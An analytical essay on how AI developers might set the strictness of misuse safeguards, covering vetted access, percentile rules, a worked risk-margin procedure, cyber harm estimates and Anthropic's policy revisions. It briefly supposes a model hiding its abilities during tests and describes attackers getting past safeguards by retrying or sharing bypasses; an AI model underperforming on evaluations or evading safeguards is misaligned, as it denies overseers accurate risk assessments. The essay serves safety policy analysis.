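Some people will respond to a block by switching to a model with weaker safeguards. This limits both the harm to legitimate users, who can often get a good enough answer from another model, and the protection that the safeguards provide. Suppose 100 attackers want to use a model, and a freely available model with no safeguards would help each of them half as much. Safeguards that cut the number of attackers using the protected model 100-fold would leave one. If the other 99 switch, the total help that attackers receive falls only about twofold, from 100 units to 50.5. Making the safeguards ten times stricter would lower it only to 50.05.

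The developer also can't monitor the people who leave. There seems to be no published count of how many blocked users, legitimate or not, switch, so the size of these effects is mostly guesswork.

### Vetted access

Vetted access lets a developer avoid much of the harm from excess caution. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes one of the more detailed schemes, which has three tiers.

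| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

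Individuals must show government identification. For the Red Team tier, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use. A testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. It normally keeps data on what participants do. It forbids some acts in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access.

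These rules shut out some legitimate users. An independent researcher can't get the Red Team tier, and a new firm without credentials has to wait a year. Reviews for that tier were taking more than two weeks because of high demand. Even approved users may have permitted work blocked. Nationality can matter too, since Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, including the first participants in a separate life sciences programme.

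OpenAI takes a similar approach to biology, described in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company offers stronger models to government laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofits that have the expertise and internal controls to use them well. It monitors their use and can narrow or revoke access. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful.

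In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares vetting to the identity checks banks must run on new customers. US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money. An AI developer without similar liability has less reason to check customers carefully, and it earns money from those it admits.

Even a few mistakes in vetting can undo a lot of protection. Suppose the public safeguards reduce harmful use 100-fold. If 1 percent of attackers pass the vetting and then face no safeguards, almost 2 percent of harmful use remains and the reduction falls to about 50-fold. This is a good reason to keep some safeguards in every tier and to limit the number of approved users.

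### The percentile rule

Once a developer has some idea of the costs, it can use a simple rule to decide how cautious to be. Suppose it can express its doubt about how strict the safeguards need to be as a probability distribution. Each unit of protection that turns out to be missing costs U, and each unit that turns out to be unnecessary costs O. Adding one more small unit saves U if the safeguards were still too weak, and wastes O if they were already strong enough. The developer should keep adding protection until the expected saving equals the expected waste. If q is the probability that the safeguards are already strong enough, this happens when

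(1 − q) × U = q × O

or q = U/(U + O). The developer should therefore set its safeguards at that percentile of the distribution. If the two errors are equally costly, this is the median. If too little protection costs three times as much per unit, it is the 75th percentile, and at 19 to 1 it is the 95th.

The rule also works in reverse, giving the cost ratio that a chosen confidence level implies. Toxicologists usually choose 95 percent confidence, which makes sense if each unit of underprotection costs 19 times as much as each unit of overprotection. The official limit for the dioxin TCDD has at least 99.5 percent confidence, which implies a ratio of at least 199 to 1. A developer that can't estimate the cost of an attack can still work out the ratio its safeguards imply and decide whether it agrees with that ratio.

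If vetted access halves the harm from excess caution without making misuse more likely, a ratio of 19 to 1 becomes 38 to 1, and the right percentile rises from the 95th to about the 97th. A developer with a good access programme should therefore make its public safeguards stricter, because fewer legitimate users depend on public access.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that each further unit of missing protection is as bad as the last, which is a bad assumption for catastrophic harm. Suppose two models each have a 95 percent chance of needing at most a 100-fold reduction in harmful use. In the remaining 5 percent of cases, the first model needs a 200-fold reduction and the second needs a 10,000-fold reduction. If the developer counts a unit of missing protection as 19 times as bad as a unit of excess protection, the rule leads to a 100-fold reduction for both. In the 5 percent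 case, the first model would then cause twice the tolerable harm, and the second would cause 100 times the tolerable harm.

That 5 percent chance adds five times the tolerable harm to the second model's average, more than all the other cases combined. When a distribution has a heavy tail like this, the developer needs to consider the average harm as well as a percentile. But the average depends mostly on the rare cases, for which there is the least evidence.

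Some decisions also can't be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when it learns they are too weak, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened. A company that has published the weights can't recall them, so if it was too lax, the mistake lasts as long as people use the model. A company that was too strict can still publish the weights later. This difference justifies a higher percentile for open weights than for the same model behind a public interface, even if the developer is equally unsure in both cases.

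The people who choose the safeguards may also bear little of the harm from an attack. Suppose the true ratio is 19 to 1, but a company bears all the losses from excess caution and only a tenth of the losses from misuse. Its own ratio is then 1.9 to 1, so it would choose roughly the 66th percentile instead of the 95th. Counting everyone's losses corrects this bias, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to put strangers at risk for users' convenience. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. They note that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

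### Strong precaution

Some people think developers shouldn't weigh the worst harms against benefits at all. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues mainly about genetically modified crops, argues that risks of ruin need a different rule from ordinary risks, because a society that repeatedly accepts a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, and no earlier benefits can make up for that. If each new model carried an independent 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 50 models would be about 40 percent. On this view, developers should have to show that their models are safe.

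The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong forms of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precautions carry their own risks, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the precautions. A safeguard that blocks a biologist may delay a vaccine, and one that blocks a security researcher may leave a flaw for an attacker to find. OpenAI makes a related argument for its biodefense programme, which is meant to give defenders capable models before a biological crisis occurs.

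Supporters of strong precaution can answer that they apply it only to risks of ruin. Many people may die if a vaccine is late, but society can recover. This is a good answer for most blocked research, but it is weaker when the research would protect against a catastrophe of the same size, such as an engineered pandemic, because then blocking the research and allowing it both risk ruin.

### Balancing costs and benefits

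Sunstein preferred to compare the costs and benefits of each option, including doing nothing, while leaving room for extra caution against catastrophes. Regulators in some industries already state how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI developer that followed this approach would state an acceptable level of risk and tighten its safeguards until the estimated risk fell below that level.

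Koessler and colleagues call risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and warn that a fixed limit on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using acceptable levels of risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible for now, since testing a model's abilities is easier than predicting attacks.

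Balancing can also favour looser safeguards, because blocked sessions are much easier to count than prevented attacks. Supporters of balancing can fairly reply that a rough estimate of prevented attacks is better than none.

### Marginal risk

Other people argue that developers should count only the danger a model adds to what attackers can already get. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), comparing the risk from a model with the risk from existing technology such as the internet. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test for added danger by training a copy to be as harmful as possible and comparing it with existing models. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards burden legitimate users while protecting almost nobody.

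The best reply is that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive models makes attackers 10 percent more likely to succeed than the model before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the models make success about 2.6 times as likely. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Some company policies take competitors' models into account when deciding which safeguards to require.

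Comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would show how much danger has accumulated. But a developer that used only that baseline would keep guarding abilities that anyone can now get for free. It makes more sense to also compare the model with current alternatives, to see whether one company's safeguards can still achieve much. The increase since 2021 shows whether governments and the industry need to act together.

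### What they disagree about

Part of the dispute is about how bad the worst attack could be. People who think a misused model could cause a catastrophe that society can't recover from have good reason to favour strong precaution. Those who expect serious but limited attacks will be more willing to weigh the benefits of safeguards against their drawbacks. Tests of a model's abilities can narrow this disagreement but can't settle it, because the damage also depends on who attacks and how well society responds.

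People also disagree about how much useful work safeguards prevent. Developers could measure this by randomly selecting some applicants to get vetted access earlier than others, then comparing how many flaws each group fixes or how quickly its research progresses. Sunstein's objection would be weaker in that field if early access made little difference, but a large difference would give the developer a strong reason to speed up its reviews.

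The case for counting only marginal risk depends on whether attackers can easily switch to another model. Testers can compare how much help different models give, but that doesn't show what a blocked attacker will do next. Some may lack the skill to run an open-weight model, and others may give up. Investigators who study real misuse could record which models each person tried and what they did after being blocked. Even a few dozen such cases would be a better guide than assuming that everyone switches or that nobody does.

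## A worked procedure for setting an AI safeguard margin

An AI developer could adapt the toxicologists' probabilistic method to work out how strict its misuse safeguards need to be. This is a construction, not established practice. The rule for combining uncertainties comes from toxicology, and the estimate of harm comes from risk models that researchers have only recently begun to build for AI. The developer would take eight steps:

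1. State how much harm is tolerable.
2. Estimate the harm the model would do without safeguards, as attempts × chance of success × harm per success.
3. List the gaps between that estimate and real attacks.
4. Give each gap a median and a spread, and record where the numbers came from.
5. Combine them.
6. Choose a percentile.
7. Convert the result into a required reduction in harmful use.
8. Check that the safeguards achieve it.

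### Tolerable harm and expected harm

Take an illustrative example, in which every figure is invented. A developer is about to release a model that can help people attack companies' computer networks. It decides that $50 million a year in extra damage is tolerable. It expects attackers to use the model in 2,000 attempts a year. About 5 percent of those attempts would have succeeded with ordinary tools, and tests suggest that 10 percent would succeed with the model. Each successful attack does $10 million of damage. Without safeguards, the model would add:

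2,000 × 0.05 × $10 million = $1 billion a year

This is 20 times the tolerable level. If every figure were exactly right, safeguards that cut harmful use 20-fold would be enough.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, because a model may attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They first estimate the harm with little or no use of AI, then the harm when attackers use the model.

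The developer also has to set a fixed baseline. Developers use different ones, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies often don't say whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker. In the example, "ordinary tools" should mean the tools of a stated year, so that a competitor's release doesn't lower the estimated harm.

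No test can determine the tolerable level of $50 million. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind such a figure: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of safeguards, and how to deal with uncertainty. A developer following this procedure should leave uncertainty out of the tolerable level, because the later steps allow for it. If it lowered the level to $10 million because it distrusted its estimates, and then added a margin for the same doubts, the safeguards would have to be five times stricter than the margin alone requires.

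The same total can also represent very different dangers. The $1 billion could come from 100 extra attacks that cost $10 million each, or from a 1 in 100 chance of one attack that costs $100 billion. Murray and colleagues expect rare catastrophes to make up a large part of the average damage, and they expect that experts who estimate averages will tend to underestimate them. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

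A single rare event may account for most of the total harm. Toxicologists handle this kind of problem by setting a limit for each effect of a chemical and adopting the strictest. A developer could likewise set a tolerable yearly frequency for catastrophic attacks, calculate the reduction needed to meet it, and apply either that reduction or the one already calculated, whichever is larger. The procedure still works with this extra calculation, provided the developer can put some number on the rare event.

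### Giving each gap a number

The developer now lists the ways its $1 billion estimate could be wrong. The spread is the 95th percentile divided by the median, as before.

| Gap | Median | Spread | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation: attackers may get more out of the model than testers did | 1.5 | 2 | Repeat tests with larger budgets and better tools |
| Test to field: real attacks differ from tests | 0.5 | 4 | Trials with people, and tests with active defenders |
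| Growth in ability before the next review | 1.5 | 2 | Past gains between reviews |
| Number of attackers | 1 | 3 | Incident records and expert estimates |

A median of 1.5 for elicitation means that the harm is probably 50% greater than the tests indicate. A median of 0.5 for test to field means that the tests probably make the model look twice as dangerous as it is. A median of 1 for the number of attackers means that the developer has no reason to think its estimate of 2,000 attempts is too high or too low, although the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

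The comparison with toxicology is weakest here. Toxicologists took their distributions from experiments on hundreds of chemicals, while AI developers have no set of past models with known test results and known real harm. To be 95 percent confident that a margin is large enough for 95 percent of models, a developer would need 59 past models and the margin would have to have been large enough for all of them. The models would also have to be independent, and successive models from one company are not.

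Developers could still build such a record for two of the four gaps. When a company retests an old model with better tools, it learns how much the first test missed. It can also record how much each model improved between reviews. After a few years, these ratios would give a rough spread for elicitation and for growth. The other two gaps are harder to record because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

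The developer has to ask experts about those gaps. In the same study, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities grew as they considered more capable models. A spread of 3 for the number of attackers may therefore be too small. A spread of 10 would more than double the final answer in the example.

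The experts' stated confidence was not a reliable guide either. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should probably be less sure of it. Some of the nine followed this pattern closely and others hardly at all.

Expert panels are also slow. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single kind of attack, so they used language models in place of experts for the other eight kinds. In the one case where they could compare the two, the language models' estimates of the chances of success were similar to the experts', but their estimates of some quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The language models' estimates also varied less from one another than the experts' did. Replacing experts with language models to save time might therefore be enough to give a developer a smaller margin.

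### Combining the gaps

Multiplying the central harm by the medians gives the median requirement:

20 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 22.5

If the gaps are independent, the four spreads combine to a factor of about 7.6, which is the margin for uncertainty. Multiplying 22.5 by 7.6 gives about 170, so a 170-fold reduction would keep the harm within the tolerable level with 95 percent confidence. Most of the increase from 20 to 170 comes from this margin, since the corrections only raise 20 to 22.5.

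A developer that took the cautious end of every gap would instead multiply 20 by 3, 2, 3 and 3 to get 1,080. If the gaps are independent, that provides about 99.9 percent confidence. The safeguards would be six times stricter than the developer intended.

But 1,080 is also the right answer for 95 percent confidence if the gaps are fully correlated, so that all are bad together. Some correlation is likely. Testers who failed to bring out a model's full ability will probably also underestimate what attackers can do with it after release. A more useful model should also attract more attackers, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out of their calculations. They expect that the chance of weak elicitation, if included, would matter more than any other input, because weak elicitation would make every estimate too low at once. If the correlation between every pair of gaps is 0.5, the example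 requires about a 490-fold reduction.

Correlation therefore changes the number a great deal, but not the method. In toxicology, the same problem at worst roughly halved a limit. It is more serious here because the developer has more gaps, and one testing mistake can affect several of them.

The developer should next measure the test-to-field gap, which contributes almost half of the total uncertainty. If a trial narrowed the gap's spread from 4 to 2 and left the median at 0.5, the required reduction would fall from 170-fold to about 115-fold. Removing all doubt about elicitation instead would only lower it from 170-fold to about 150-fold. If the trial showed that the tests don't overstate the danger, the median would rise to 1 and the requirement to about 230-fold, even though the developer would be less uncertain.

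One technical weakness is that a lognormal curve has no upper limit, whereas a chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. With the elicitation, test-to-field and growth factors all at their 95th percentiles, the extra chance of success would be 18 times the original 5 percentage points, or 90 points, which is barely possible. If the developer had started from 20 points, the result would be 360 points, which is impossible. Murray and colleagues avoid this by modeling probabilities with a curve that stops at 100 percent.

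### When the percentile misleads

The choice of the 95th percentile depends on how the developer weighs misuse against excess caution. The 75th percentile would require a 52-fold reduction and the 99th about 390-fold.

A hidden ability could create the kind of heavy tail that a percentile does not capture. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that the tests completely missed a serious ability, such as attacking much larger targets, which would make the harm 100 times greater. The 95th percentile rises only from 170 to about 220, but the average harm triples. If the chance is 10 percent instead, the 95th percentile rises to about 2,250.

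The developer can't tell from tests whether the chance is 2 percent or 10 percent, because the model would look the same in both cases. The percentile step therefore doesn't work for any model that might be hiding what it can do. The developer would need separate evidence that the model is not underperforming before relying on the 170.

### Checking the safeguards

A 170-fold reduction leaves about 0.6 percent of harmful use. That already rules out open weights and any vetting scheme that gives 1 percent of attackers access without safeguards.

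Blocking a given share of harmful requests may not reduce harm by the same share, because attackers can try again. If one request in 170 gets through, someone who tries 170 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. It is more informative to measure how much work an attacker has to do, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long it takes, adds time for banned accounts, and estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that long.

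Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 300 hours. If half of would-be attackers would spend 100 hours but only 1 in 200 would spend the required 400, the safeguards cut attacks 100-fold. That is below the target in the example, although the red team may find it impressive.

The developer will also be unsure of this estimate and should treat it as a fifth gap. If the spread is a factor of 3, the safeguards need a median estimated reduction of about 225-fold. Requiring the pessimistic estimate to reach 170-fold would raise the median to 510-fold, because it adds one worst-case assumption to another.

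Unlike chemicals, attackers also adapt. One attacker who gets past a safeguard can tell all the others how, whereas a person who is unusually sensitive to a pesticide can't make anyone else sensitive. A reduction measured before release may therefore collapse within a day. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working after release and repairing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning.

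They tested that deadline in a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely. The risk took about three months to pass the tolerable level, because each attack needed weeks or months of work, so a month was fast enough. They concede that this does not work for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in about five hours, so a monthly repair cycle would be far too slow for some cyber attacks. For those, adaptation defeats the last step unless the developer can detect and stop misuse within hours.

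### A real calculation for cyber attacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published an expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that total among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add.

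For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They supposed that the model would add 10 percent more attempts, that 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, and that each success would do $4 million of damage:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten kinds of attack totaled $67.9 billion a year with ordinary public access. This figure was then multiplied by an exposure factor for each release condition.

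| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted users reflects who is likely to pass the checks. Low-skilled criminals rarely would, but a government's hackers could by posing as a legitimate firm.

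To reduce the harm to $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, a 68-fold reduction. A benchmark of $500 million would require about 0.74 percent. Anterola and colleagues call these figures targets for auditors to check, not evidence that any existing safeguards meet them. They assumed the exposure factors without measurements to support them.

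The 68-fold figure is also a central estimate with no margin. If cybercrime really costs $1 trillion a year, the figure doubles to 136-fold. If the total uncertainty were as large as in the invented example, 95 percent confidence would require a reduction of about 510-fold, more than the roughly 210-fold assumed for vetted access.

The paper's own numbers show the test-to-field gap. The 60 percent success rate is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview took over a test network with no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same chance by multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack. They got 8.4 percent, about seven times lower, and did not resolve the difference.

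Using the lower figure would reduce the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because 73 percent of the harm comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks by less skilled criminals. By this method, even a model that never took over the test network would add about $50 billion in harm a year and would need a 50-fold reduction. The capability test therefore has little effect on how strict the safeguards have to be, even though the method is meant to connect the two.

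The $1 billion benchmark adds to the problem. It comes from laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk. California's law counts damage from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare the benchmark with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Calculating the harm from common crime and major intrusions separately, each with its own tolerable level, would fix both problems.

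They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against common crime. But even if defenders cancelled out all of the added common crime, about $18 billion of added harm a year would remain. Anterola and colleagues are firmest in concluding that unrestricted public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, the added harm would be $13.6 billion, so their other assumptions would also have to overstate the harm about 14-fold to overturn that conclusion.

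Murray and colleagues similarly advise against using the exact numbers from their nine cyber models for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree. A developer should likewise treat the 170 in the example as a sign that 20-fold is too lax and that the test-to-field gap needs work.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological attacks and concluded that there was too little data. For cyber attacks, all three terms have some connection to recorded events, but nobody has observed how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks with modern tools, how often they would succeed, or how many people would die. Experts can estimate these terms, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks.

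Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the past rate, but that limit is loose. Twenty years without a successful attack would be compatible with a true rate of one every seven years, and would give no information about the rate after a much more capable model became available.

Researchers don't agree on the structure of the calculation either. If an attacker must complete several stages in a row, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so one very difficult stage keeps the overall chance low. But if a stage can be completed in two independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance of completing it is 19 percent. Counting only one route therefore underestimates the attacker's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues add that automated laboratories and specialised biology models may be making the difficult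 stages easier.

They also found no biological test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models and is generally accepted by researchers. They could only describe a possible future trigger. Experts would estimate the uplift at each of the hardest stages, and stronger safeguards would apply if the combined uplift exceeded a preset ratio, such as twofold, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results.

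A developer could still get a number from the procedure. But if the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm each had a spread of 30, the 95th percentile would be about 360 times the median, and the median would be a guess. EPA's reviewers advised against setting any limit for chemicals with too many large gaps in the data. For biology, the procedure fails at its second step because the data are lacking.

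### A cruder default

When a step fails, the simplest fallback is to copy the original default factors. If the developer can estimate the central harm but not the spreads, it could apply a factor of 3 for each gap it has not studied. The example has four such gaps, and toxicologists round the product of four 3s to 100, so the required reduction would be 2,000-fold.

That is about twelve times stricter than the calculated 170, but it has the advantages of the toxicological defaults, including a reward for better data. Each gap the developer studied could reduce the requirement, by about threefold if the gap turned out not to matter. However, nobody has checked whether 3 is the right size, much as nobody had checked the factor of 100 in 1954.

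Developers may not need exact factors, because they can't measure a 2,000-fold reduction precisely or adjust their safeguards that finely. Murray and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal to sort AI risks into bands that each span a factor of ten or more. In the example, 115, 170, 225 and 490 all fall between 100 and 1,000. A developer that only had to choose a band could ignore most of the argument about correlation. It would gain nothing from narrowing the test-to-field gap, since 170 and 115 are in the same band.

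For biology, the default can't start from a central estimate, so it would have to be a release condition. For example, a developer could offer advanced biology help only to vetted users until named studies were done. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not name the studies in advance. Raman and colleagues support acting on such rough rules, arguing for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety when data are limited.

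Clymer and colleagues warn, however, that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If a default tier caught every new model, people would soon stop treating it as a sign of danger. The tier would work better if developers could move a model out of it with evidence they could realistically collect, such as a trial with current models, rather than proof that no attack will ever succeed.

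## Rules for tightening and loosening the margin

A developer will have to change its margin as new tests resolve some uncertainties and new models create others. It will often want to do this just before a release, when a smaller margin would be convenient. The developer can make it harder to change the margin for bad reasons by writing down the reason for each part of the margin, stating in advance what evidence would change it, setting a review date, appointing a reviewer with no stake in the result, and recording every change.

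Take the invented cyber model that needed a 170-fold reduction in harmful use. Much of its margin covered the gap between tests and real attacks. The developer's entry for that part might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current values | Median 0.5, spread 4 |
| Reason | The test network had no defenders, so tests probably overstate the danger |
| Evidence that would change it | A test against active defenders. If it cuts the spread to 2, the requirement falls to about 115-fold. If it also shows that the tests don't overstate the danger, the requirement rises to about 230-fold |
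| Next review | In six months, or before the next model's release if that is sooner |
| Reviewer | An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer |
| Record | Old and new values, date, who approved the change, and whether it was looser or stricter |

If the reasons for a margin aren't written down, nobody can tell which part of it to remove when a study fills a gap in knowledge. Toxicologists kept their safety factor of 100 even though they changed their justification for it several times.

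If nobody specifies in advance what evidence would change the margin, people argue about what a result means after seeing it, as EPA and the consultants did over GenX. The US law on children and pesticides required only "reliable" data for dropping the extra safety factor, and EPA usually dropped it.

A margin with no review date tends to stay where it is, whether too large or too small. A reviewer with a stake in the release has a reason to accept weak evidence for loosening. Without a record, small changes add up unnoticed. Five successive cuts of one fifth each would lower a 170-fold requirement to about 56-fold.

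### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic has publicly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, so outsiders can check how well it meets these requirements. In the first version, Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because it had to act on some rules before it could write others.

That version set a numerical margin, with tests that Anthropic aimed to design to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) short of a dangerous level. The company also promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. A model that just missed triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the dangerous level.

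Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. According to its log of policy updates (2026), the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions." To set the warning at the right point, it would have had to predict how a model trained with six times as much effective compute would score. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Under the new policy, Anthropic asked testers to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how much further progress would change the results.

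The same review found that the latest tests finished three days late and that some left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods.

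Toxicologists use a default safety factor when data are missing, but Anthropic responded to missing data by dropping its sixfold buffer. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic could not locate the point six times below its threshold, while a toxicologist can always divide a dose by 10. Anthropic could more easily have kept a buffer stated in test scores, such as a warning at half the threshold score.

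The revision that removed the allowance for progress between tests also doubled the time between them, although a longer interval calls for a larger allowance. The company kept the rule about fourfold increases. It wrote that numerical predictions "may become necessary" but did not say what would make them necessary.

The revision was stricter in another respect because it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. This requirement later led Anthropic to protect Opus 4 as a precaution.

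### Rules that changed as they began to bind

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes and, for most versions, a marked-up copy. It doesn't say in the list whether each change makes the policy stricter or looser, so the last column below is a judgement.

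| Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the buffer, lengthened the test interval, required an argument that a model is far enough below each threshold | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
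| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause, added regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let the company's trustees demand outside review | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Required public notice of redactions, let fewer employees see the full risk reports | Mixed |

The May 2025 change took effect on May 14, and Anthropic released Opus 4 under the revised security standard later that month. The company reasoned that the main danger was many people getting unguarded access, that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but the company could have made it at any time, and it did so days before it first had to meet the standard.

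Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened its commitments the most. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version kept thresholds but moved the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, so it promised instead to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it.

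In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse. They became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they preferred honesty about its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

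In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects that this leaves outsiders depending on the companies' judgement, which advance commitments were meant to avoid.

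### The threshold for novel weapons

The May 2026 change is a good test of this charge. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. From May 26, it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

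A model must now do more to cross the threshold, because replacing an expert is harder than helping a team significantly. But the harm required is smaller, because weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 now count. The new wording also sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 the next month and placed it near the new threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the threshold as worded in February, if the weapons were destructive enough.

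The change probably made little difference to the safeguards, because those planned for a model over the threshold are the same in both versions and Anthropic blocked almost all biology on the public model anyway. The change had more effect on what Anthropic had to admit. Anthropic recommends that models over this threshold have security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, and its risk reports must discuss whether it meets such recommendations. It had already conceded that a determined state might gain access to the model's biological abilities.

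Mowshowitz argues that if developers could never relax a rule, they would never dare to write a strict one. He would allow loosening but set a much higher bar for it, especially when a pending event prompts the change. One way to set that bar would be to apply stricter thresholds immediately and looser ones only from the model after next. A developer with a good reason to loosen would lose a few months, but nobody would have to work out whether the coming release had influenced the decision.

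### Outside reviewers

Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The same two people also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if the trustees ask for it, or if a model can dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The trustees did not ask for a review of the August report.

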